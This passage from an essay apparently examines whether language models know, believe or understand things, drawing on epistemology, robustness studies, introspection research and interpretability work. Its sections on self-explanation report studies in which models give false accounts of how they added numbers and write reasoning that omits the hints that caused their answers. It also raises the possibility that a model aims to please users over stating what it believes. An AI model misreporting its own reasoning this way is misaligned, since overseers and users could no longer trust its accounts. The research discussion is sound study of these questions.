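Computer scientists have often used a much simpler standard, on which a model knows a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model may fill in "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) instead takes five definitions from epistemology, restates them for language models and proposes a way to test each. In the paper, a model believes p if it is much more confident of p than of the alternatives.

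| Definition | The model knows p if | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that rules p out | Ask about p, about its consequences and about claims that conflict with it |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and people can identify a justification | Trace the answer to training text that states p, or check a line of reasoning that leads to p |
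| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | On the crudest version, see whether the model outputs p |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | Show that the answer came from text that the model distinguishes from unreliable text |
| Useful true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and it is probably right about relevant things that follow | As for coherent true belief, but use only relevant consequences and allow some errors |

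Fierro and colleagues tested some of these accounts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. Asked directly, the model answered that they are. It also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. If mammals don't lay eggs and platypuses do, then platypuses aren't mammals. This contradicts the model's first answer, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that it fails the test for coherent true belief.

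The model does better on two of the other definitions. When Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step, it listed features that platypuses share with other mammals, noted that they are unusual in laying eggs, and put them in a special group, the monotremes. Fierro and colleagues count this as a justification, provided that someone has checked the steps. They also credit the model with useful true belief, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so will rarely mislead anyone.

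A model's failure to meet the coherence requirement is no evidence that it differs from people. A zoology teacher might tell a class that mammals don't lay eggs and still know that platypuses are mammals. People use such sentences as generalizations with exceptions, and the contradiction appears only if "mammals" means every mammal. More importantly, nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many consequences, including theorems that no mathematician has thought of, so under a definition that requires believing them all, people don't know the axioms either.

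The success on justification is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model wrote its explanation in reply to a separate question, and the test doesn't show that the reasons it gave helped produce the original "yes". They are still reasons for the answer, but most epistemologists think a justification must also be what the belief is based on.

There is no settled test yet for intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to tell from a network's internal activity whether it is recalling a fact or guessing. Such a measurement would be valuable, but a sceptic could accept it and still say that a network can't aim at anything because it has no motives.

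"Defining Knowledge: Bridging Epistemology and Large Language Models" recommends against using the definition that treats knowledge as basic, since on the crudest version a model would know whatever it outputs. The definition is based on Williamson's view that knowledge can't be analyzed into belief plus other ingredients. But Williamson also holds that only truths can be known, whereas the paper's formal version allows a falsehood into the knowledge bank, so it is a poor guide to what he would conclude about models.

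### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 called themselves philosophers and about 38 computer scientists. Respondents rated a plain-language statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

The virtue definition was the most popular, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. Justified true belief was also fairly popular, at 47% and 57%. The groups differed on true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. Most philosophers (60%) rejected useful true belief, while computer scientists split almost evenly. Both groups, including 84% of philosophers, rejected the idea that knowledge is basic, though for the reason just given they may not have been rejecting Williamson's view.

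Asked whether language models know things now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory, with 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists saying yes. Few objected to the general idea of a knower that isn't human, which only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists rejected. (The question didn't separate machines from animals.)

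These figures show what volunteers from mailing lists and research groups thought about the models of 2024. Eleven percent of the philosophers is about six people. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. That may be partly why, but the groups were fairly close on the two definitions they liked best and far apart on whether models know. They may also have disagreed about what the models could do. The computer scientists tended to report a better understanding of language models, and the philosophers a better understanding of epistemology, so it isn't obvious whose answers should count for more.

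### Do language models believe anything?

Several of these definitions require belief of some kind, and high confidence in an answer is a thin notion of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein use a more demanding one. They say that, on nearly every theory, believing something involves both representing the world in a certain way and being disposed to act accordingly. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Language models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the output and, in the case of color words, are related to one another much as the colors are. They think it is still an open question whether the models have the required dispositions to act.

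Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to explain the model's behavior by a steady set of beliefs and goals. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a different believer, so that one wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. The second is that a model may have one steady goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and often output things it doesn't believe.

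Neither reply is very satisfying. Positing separate believers can't explain why an answer changes when someone rephrases a question within a single conversation. The appeal to insincerity could excuse any inconsistency, unless researchers have an independent way to find out what the model believes. Some claim to have found an internal marker that separates sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued elsewhere that these studies are flawed.

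Language-model agents, which can edit files, browse the web and run programs, are a stronger case. An agent asked to repair a large piece of software may break the job into steps, make a change, run a test and try something else if the test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the test to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications: the user supplies the goal, each session begins without any memory of the last, and training has left a patchwork of tendencies instead of a settled order of priorities.

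The first two complications don't seem decisive. An employer may set someone's goals for the day, and a man with severe amnesia can still believe it is raining. The patchwork matters more. If a system's behavior reflects whichever tendency a prompt happens to trigger, attributing beliefs to it won't help anyone predict what it does next.

Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you can change your mind in response to strong evidence against it. A language model's stored numbers no longer change once it is finished, so it might seem to fail this requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can adapt within a conversation. If the traveler pastes in a notice that Koraku-en is closed for repairs, the chatbot may stop recommending a visit, although it will still recommend one to the next person who asks. The network's activity during that conversation responded to the evidence,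 but what it had stored did not. On Helton's requirement, the model might have beliefs that last as long as the chat.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. On this account, Cappelen and Dever do not first choose a theory of belief and then check whether models meet each of its conditions. People ordinarily do the same with one another. They decide that a guide believes what she says about a garden without first choosing a theory. But a sceptic will say that a system without beliefs could learn to imitate answering questions, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts its starting point.

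Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated that doubt with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to imitate either of them, but it has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no idea what one of the islanders meant if she described a catapult she had just invented. A language model is in a similar position because it has learned only from text.

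Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent. They point out that text about cats exists because of cats, so a long causal chain connects the animals to the model. A clever enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many current models also take in images, so an argument about text alone would not apply to them even if it succeeded.

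*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) assesses two general arguments that language models have no mental states. The first is based on their uneven performance. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorized the answers. The second is that the origins of models' behavior can be explained without mentioning beliefs.

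Grzankowski and colleagues answer the argument from uneven performance by saying that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure better. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

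They find neither argument decisive and defend what they call modest inflationism. On this view, our ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives us some reason to attribute them to language models, though further evidence can defeat that reason. They apply the view to states that may require relatively little of a system, including knowledge, belief and desire, and urge much more caution about consciousness. They also think we should take such attributions literally unless another reading is more plausible.

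One argument for crediting language models with beliefs is that we would credit a lifelong pen-pal with a mind without ever having seen him. That seems right about pen-pals, but in the past only people could write such letters. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their output would sound like a believer's whether or not they had beliefs. Conversation is therefore weaker evidence in their case, and experiments on the network and on what agents do over long tasks matter more. The view that they have beliefs is most convincing as a reply to people who think they can rule out beliefs in advance.

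Whether language models have beliefs depends heavily on what "belief" means. If a belief is a state that represents the world and consistently guides what a system does, researchers can look for beliefs in language models, and they have found some of the evidence they need. The same experiments settle very little if a belief must also be something its owner cares about or consciously accepts. The table separates what researchers could still learn about the models from what depends on the meaning of "knows" or "believes".

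| Account | Do language models satisfy it? | Open questions about the models | Open questions about the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental knowledge | Yes, on subjects where their answers are reliable | Which subjects those are | Whether a state that serves prediction can count as ordinary knowledge |
| Worldly knowledge | In part | How far their world models extend and how well they fit together | How good a world model has to be |
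| Davies's tacit knowledge | Probably, for some facts | Whether related answers share a cause before anyone edits the network | Whether a stored rule that may be false should be called knowledge |
| Coherent true belief | No, and neither do people | None that would change the verdict | Whether knowledge can require so much |
| Justified true belief | Sometimes, if reasons produced afterwards count | Whether those reasons helped to produce the answer | What counts as a justification |
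| Knowledge as basic | Only on the crudest version | Whether any part of a network stores only what it knows | Whether output alone could ever be knowledge |
| Intellectual virtue | Unknown | Whether a network recalls and guesses in different ways | Whether a system without motives can aim at the truth |
| Useful true belief | Often | How often they are wrong about what follows | Which consequences are relevant |
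| Reliabilism | Yes on reliable subjects, if they have beliefs | Whether their internal states guide them steadily enough | Whether belief takes more than that |

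## What repetition and self-explanation show

A traveler asks a chatbot which city the garden Koraku-en is in, and it answers "Okayama". Her friend asks it where he should go to see Koraku-en, and it answers "Kyoto". The traveler got the right answer, but apparently only because of how she phrased the question. If she asks how the chatbot reached its answer, it will probably produce a fluent explanation, which may be false. A changing answer is much better evidence that a system doesn't really know something than a false explanation is, though people tend to take either as proof.

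### Could it easily have been wrong?

Many philosophers think you know something only if you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. They call this requirement safety, and Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson have defended versions of it. It explains why lucky guesses aren't knowledge. Someone who locates Koraku-en by sticking a pin in a map of Japan may correctly hit Okayama, but the pin could easily have landed somewhere else.

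The requirement is that the same method could not easily have produced a false answer to the same question. Koraku-en has been in Okayama for more than three hundred years, so the claim that it is there could not easily have been false, even if the person making it relied on a pin. But the pin could easily have led to a different answer, which would have been false. Rewording the question is a good way to apply this test to a chatbot, because the traveler could easily have used other words, and the garden would still have been in Okayama.

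Suppose there are twenty ways of asking where Koraku-en is, and Model A gives the right answer to 19 of them and Model B to 11. The traveler happens to choose a wording that works for both. Of the other 19 wordings, one would have failed with A and nine with B. Two travelers who choose different wordings at random would both get the right answer 90% of the time from A (19/20 × 18/19), but only 29% of the time from B (11/20 × 10/19).

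By this standard, B's right answer looks lucky and A's mostly doesn't, but the kind of wording B fails on matters as well as the number. If all nine are in the style of a Victorian guidebook, the traveler was unlikely to use them. How B fails also matters. If it answers "I don't know" all nine times, it could easily have failed to answer, but its right answer is still safe because it could not easily have been wrong.

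B is not guessing either, since Japan has hundreds of cities and a guesser would rarely name Okayama even once. But a perfectly consistent answer can be wrong, as with the museum chatbot's stored label.

### How often answers change

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording questions affected the answers of 13 models. They used a model to reword the questions and discarded any rewording that failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed 92–98% of the time that both questions asked exactly the same thing. The researchers also turned off the randomness in how models usually pick words, so that any change in the answer had to come from the rewording.

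On a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, the most accurate of the 13 was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. It answered 38.3% of the questions correctly as originally worded and averaged 37.4% across the different wordings. Anyone who saw only these averages would conclude that wording hardly matters. But it answered just 25.0% of the questions correctly in every wording, and 49.2% in at least one. So about a third of its original right answers disappeared under some rewording. (The exact figures depend on how many rewordings one tries, since each is another chance to fail and another chance to succeed by luck.)

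*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed. Reasoning before answering can help. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly answered every wording of 31.9% of questions about common misconceptions without reasoning first and 61.5% with it, though the two sets of questions weren't identical.

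Faghih and colleagues regard a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign of latent knowledge. They tried to bring out this knowledge by having models reword each question before answering, and six of the seven models gave more right answers. For some of them, the harm outweighed the benefit. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would have been better off with the original model.

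### Stored but out of reach

A model that gets a question wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these possibilities using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test for storage, they gave a model the text of an article up to the point where the fact appears, then checked whether it could finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test for recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two ran in the same direction as the article, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two ran in reverse, such as which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

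By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When the models could reason first, they failed on only 11–12%. In models built for such reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not stored. This would be expected if reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Reverse questions were harder for most models, but not when the model only had to pick the right answer from a list.

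Calderon and colleagues also ran 104 statistical tests for an effect of phrasing and found none. Their tests compared overall performance under two styles of phrasing, so this doesn't contradict the other results. In the other study, GPT-4.1's average also barely changed, although many of its individual answers did.

Does a model know a fact that it has stored but can't recall? Calderon and colleagues compare such facts to a name on the tip of someone's tongue. We say that a person knows the name if she remembers it a minute later. But she can usually tell that she hasn't remembered it yet, whereas a model may output a wrong name with no sign that recall has failed. The storage test also gives the model a strong hint. A student who can finish a sentence from her textbook but can't answer a simple question about it may have learned only the sentence.

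The difference between storage and recall matters for Model B, which was right for 11 of 20 wordings. If it has stored the garden's location, its right answers come from what it learned, and it goes wrong because some wordings don't trigger recall. Its method never goes wrong if we describe it as "recalling the stored fact", but goes wrong nearly half the time if we describe it as "answering questions about Koraku-en". This is the generality problem again, and safety doesn't solve it. The traveler should go by the second description because they can't see whether the model has recalled something or made it up.

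### What people get wrong about their own minds

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) uses an example from the psychologist George Miller. A woman who is asked for her mother's maiden name will answer at once, but if she is then asked how she came up with it, she can usually say only that it just came to her. Nobody concludes from her inability to explain the answer that she doesn't know the name.

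People have much more to say about their opinions and choices, but Nisbett and Wilson argue that what they say is often wrong. Their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one thing and compare groups, which can show what affected people without asking them. In one, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own view. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved toward the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported the opinion they now held, so they knew their current view but were wrong about how they had reached it.

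In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, passers-by judged identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They heavily favored the pair on the far right, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost all said no.

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves by applying a general theory of what causes such choices. Softness, unlike being on the right, is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings. They accept that people's explanations are sometimes correct, but think this happens when the real cause is also the plausible one. A correct self-explanation therefore doesn't prove that the person looked inward.

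*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The objection has some merit. A shopper might report accurately that she chose the last pair because it felt softest, and be wrong only about why it felt that way, because she had no way to notice the effect of its position.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes the original choice-blindness experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They objected on 13% of these trials. On most of the others they appeared to accept the photograph and explained a choice they hadn't made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice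 Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerized version in Singapore with five swaps for each of 32 people, who objected immediately on 27 of the 160 swapped trials (16.9%). But by the time the researchers had asked whether there had been any problems, 24 of the 32 had mentioned the swaps.

That suggests that people notice more than they say. Grassi and colleagues tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people, a computer sometimes presented the picture a person had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants' pupils widened on these trials whether or not they said anything, and Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect a swap but hesitate to report it. This isn't conclusive, because pupils might react to something a person hasn't consciously noticed, but it makes 13% a poor estimate of how often people notice the swap.

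The stocking study is better evidence than the swapped-photograph study that people can be mistaken about the causes of their choices, since the shoppers had less reason to hide anything. The photograph study does show that an explanation's fluency is weak evidence of its truth, because even participants who noticed the swap and kept quiet gave reasons that could not have produced their choice.

None of this takes away people's knowledge of the answers themselves, any more than the chicken-sexers' trouble in explaining their skill takes away theirs.

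### How a model adds 36 and 59

Language models also produce explanations of themselves, and researchers can sometimes look inside a model to check them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company Anthropic makes, adds 36 and 59. They traced the answer in four stages:

1. They built a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognizable thing.
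2. They calculated which features contributed to the answer "95" and drew a diagram of how those features affected one another.
3. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active, which showed what it responded to.
4. They altered features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

The diagram shows two routes that run at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

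The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it was active when the model was about to write the year of a journal's 36th volume, which it could work out from the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the answer.

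The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the diagram shows a rough estimate instead of a carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the method taught in schools. But training directly shapes how it adds, whether or not anyone has written that method down. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people, who also give the explanation one would expect for someone in their position.

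This example is one sum in one model from 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The substitute network also imitates the original imperfectly, so the diagram may leave out other routes. The example shows that a model can give a right answer and a wrong account of how it got there, but not how often this happens.

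### Reasoning written before the answer

The model explained its addition after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can help cause the answer, since a model works from the text it has already written, but it may leave out other causes.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the change, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models date from early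 2025, and the figures may differ for later ones. Like Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the method has the strength of identifying a cause without relying on what the subject says about it.

Written reasoning can also help a model without being an argument for its answer. Calderon and colleagues found that it helped models recall many simple facts that don't need to be worked out in steps, such as where a band first played. They cite related work suggesting that the extra text lets a model do more computation and brings up related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve. Similarly, running through the alphabet can help a person remember a name without giving her any reason to think the name is right.

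### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

A model that is wrong about how it adds might still be able to report other things about its internal state, but it is hard to tell a real report from a plausible invention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by planting the state first. For example, he recorded a model's internal activity just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the "dust" pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything.

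A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a planted thought and named the right concept. It also had to report noticing something before it wrote the planted word, because after that it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best combination of settings. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect a thought.

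The planted patterns might simply have made the model more likely to answer yes, so Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Yes answers did not become more common. The patterns might also have led the model to report a detection because this let it talk about the planted word. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. When he planted random patterns that stood for nothing in particular, the model reported a detection on 9 of 100 trials, and only because these patterns were much stronger.

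These controls make it hard to dismiss the successes as guesses, but successful trials remain a minority. In one trial with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. He warns that even in successful trials, the model may invent details such as how the thought "feels".

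Another of his experiments resembles studies of choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also planted the "bread" pattern in the model's activity before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. So its reply depended partly on an internal record of what it had been about to write, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation. Falsifying that record can make the model misreport its own intentions.

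*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows up this work with a similar task, in which the prompt tells the model that half of the trials are controls. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, notes that people have access to only a small part of what their brains process. It reports a similar division in language models, where only some of the internal activity can be put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that this reportable part lies in a band of intermediate layers. They helped to develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain.

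If that division is real, it could explain why a model can sometimes name a planted concept but misdescribe how it adds. The concept would be in the reportable part, while the two routes to 95 would be outside it. Either way, reporting *what* is represented differs from reporting *how* an answer was produced. Even a model that detected every planted word might know no more about its own arithmetic than people know about how they retrieve a name.

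### Two uses for an explanation

The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is a false description of what the model did, but it is still a valid proof that the answer is 95. Anyone who can add can check the proof, wherever it came from. But it doesn't explain how the model works. Someone who believed it did would expect the model to add very long numbers just as well, because carrying works for numbers of any length. The two routes that the researchers found don't guarantee this.

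If a belief can be justified only by what it is based on, the schoolbook method can't justify the model's original "95". For a reliabilist, the false account doesn't affect whether the answer is justified, as long as the two routes usually give the right sum.

Similarly, suppose the museum's chatbot writes that the classifier labeled a fragment "Toltec" because of a curl in the painted border. Archaeologists can check whether such curls are more common on Toltec ware. The builders can test whether the classifier used the curl by covering it in the photograph and running the classifier again. If the label doesn't change, the chatbot's account of the process is probably false, but this doesn't affect how well the curl supports the label.

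The curl can even be stronger evidence if the classifier didn't use it. In the test that included the blackened fragments, the classifier labeled 220 pieces "Toltec", and 200 of them (91%) were. Suppose the curl appears on 60% of Toltec pieces and 30% of others, regardless of how the classifier labels them. Then 120 of the 200 Toltec pieces have it, along with 6 of the 20 mislabeled ones. So if a visitor sees the curl on a piece labeled "Toltec", the chance that the piece is Toltec rises from 91% to 95% (120 of 126). But if the classifier had labeled pieces "Toltec" only when it detected a curl, all 220 would have one, and seeing it would leave the chance at 91%.

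The false account causes harm when she uses it to decide where to trust the classifier. If she believes that the classifier relies on the curl, she will trust it on all fragments where the curl is clear, including burnt ones, where its "Toltec" labels are usually wrong.

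## Attributing understanding to systems their operators cannot explain

The builders of the museum's classifier can test it on as many fragments as they like and still have no idea what it responds to. Some people conclude that a system nobody can explain cannot understand anything. Whether that follows depends on what understanding is, and most philosophers think understanding takes more than knowing that something is true.

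### Knowing that a bowl cracked and understanding why

Suppose a bowl cracks in a kiln because the clay was still damp and the water inside it turned to steam. An apprentice who finds the pieces knows that the bowl cracked. Once the potter tells her the clay was damp, she can also say why it cracked. But if she has no idea what dampness has to do with cracking, most people would say she doesn't yet understand why it happened.

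Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes what the apprentice lacks as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the bowl cracked has the right belief about the cause and, in suitable circumstances, can

- follow another person's explanation of why it cracked,
- explain why it cracked in her own words,
- conclude that a bowl will probably crack when she learns that it is damp,
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a thick figurine that has dried only on the outside,
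- give dampness as the explanation when she learns that the bowl cracked, and
- give the right explanation in a similar case, such as a wet stone that bursts in a campfire.

An apprentice who has only memorized "It was damp" can repeat this about the bowl, but she won't know what to say when someone asks about the figurine or the stone. A potter who has lost her voice still understands, because she could explain if she could speak.

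In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding is simply knowledge. On this view, the apprentice knows a little about why the bowl cracked and therefore understands a little. The potter also knows about steam, thickness and drying times, so she understands more. The abilities Hills lists would then be things people can normally do with such knowledge, not an additional part of understanding.

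Kareem Khalifa also treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, but he ties it to science. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), he says that a person has minimal understanding if she believes, roughly correctly, that one thing explains another. Her understanding improves as she grasps more of the relevant causes and as her grasp becomes more like that of scientists who compare an explanation with its rivals. A ceramics chemist who has ruled out rapid cooling as the cause of the bowl's crack understands the crack better than the potter who assumes the bowl was damp.

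All three link understanding to explanations. Peter Lipton argued in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) that people can understand things without them. One of his examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from the earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backward against the stars. Someone who watches the model can see how this happens as the earth overtakes Mars, and may understand it without being able to put it into words. Lipton thought that an explanation must be communicable, so he concluded that this person understands but has no explanation. Khalifa replies that a good explanation would give at least as much understanding as the model does. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the viewer understood nothing before hearing an explanation.

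Suppose the pottery buys a program that weighs and photographs each piece and outputs only "safe" or "will crack". It is nearly always right. On Hills's account, it doesn't understand why pots crack, since it can neither follow an explanation nor give one. For Sliwa, the program would have to know why they crack, not just predict that they will. Khalifa requires a belief about what explains the cracking, and nothing in the program's output suggests that it has one. Lipton's view is the most favourable to attributing understanding to the program. If it also predicts correctly what would happen to the same bowl after another day of drying, it may have picked up information about causes that it can't express. But Lipton was writing about people, and his argument doesn't establish that a program's internal states could amount to a grasp of anything.

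None of them requires a system to explain *itself*. The potter can say why the bowl cracked without being able to say how her brain worked that out. So a chatbot that gives a false account of how it adds 36 and 59 may still understand addition if it meets the other requirements.

### Opaque to whom, and in what way

Paul Humphreys defined opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowing its results. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. On this definition, the classifier could be opaque to a visitor but not to its builders, or opaque to its builders this year but not next. Not knowing even one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so many processes that people use with confidence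 are opaque to them.

People can also know one thing about a program and not another. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

| Kind | What a person knows | Example from the pottery |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The algorithm that the whole system carries out | The program estimates how much water is left in the clay |
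| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | Which lines of code compare weight with size |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | On Tuesday the scales were stuck |

If engineers had written the program by hand, they would know its algorithm but might not know about the scales. With a trained network, they can read all the code and record every number in a run without finding out what rule the network follows, so they mainly lack functional transparency.

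Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, make a similar point using a scheme from David Marr, who held that understanding a system like the brain requires knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out that procedure. Engineers know the material and basic arithmetic of language models very well, and they chose the training objective. Yet they can't predict from this knowledge what a model will be able to do.

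### Does opacity rule out understanding?

Something can understand even if nobody can explain how it works. Aristotle understood that the moon goes dark in a lunar eclipse because the earth comes between it and the sun. Neither he nor anyone else at the time could have explained how his brain made this possible, and he thought the brain's job was to cool the blood. People sometimes argue that a chatbot doesn't understand what it says because nobody can explain how it works, but the same reasoning would imply that Aristotle didn't understand eclipses.

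A system's opacity also depends on who examines it and when, but reading its code doesn't make it start or stop understanding. Transparency isn't evidence of understanding either. Engineers can explain every step a pocket calculator takes, but they don't conclude that it understands arithmetic.

A sceptic can reply that nobody needed to look inside Aristotle's head to judge that he understood eclipses. He could explain them and say what followed from his explanation, and we have long experience of what accompanies these abilities in human beings. We have no such experience with a new kind of machine. The sceptic can therefore argue that opacity removes evidence we would need to distinguish understanding from a shortcut, without claiming that opaque systems lack understanding.

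Ned Block described an extreme shortcut, a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Language models don't work like that, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But they memorize some of that data, and they exploit patterns that happen to go with right answers. Millière and Buckner therefore apply a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability the task is supposed to measure. A model can perform well without the competence if the test questions were in its training data. It can also have the competence and perform badly because something unrelated interferes.

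This version of the argument is much harder to answer, but it supports suspending judgment rather than denying that a system understands. How long to suspend judgment depends on what other evidence researchers can get, and they can get some of it without examining the system's internal workings.

Researchers can test a system's understanding by changing a familiar question so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. In a test of whether children grasp that other people can have false beliefs, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, passed tests of this sort. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to recognize that this changed what the person would believe.

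Later work suggests that many errors like this, which look like memorized answers, have another explanation. A model that has learned only from text may not infer that people can see into a transparent bag. When researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared, so some of the failures came from missing that inference rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs.

Researchers can also control what a system learns from. English verbs must agree with their subjects even when another noun comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." Millière and Buckner cite models that learned only from text in which the verb stood right next to its subject. These models still chose the right form when many words separated the two, which they could not have done by copying what they had seen or by agreeing with the nearest noun. In other experiments, researchers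 erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at making verbs agree. This shows that the model had been using the information, which could not be concluded just from finding it there.

### Addition on a circle

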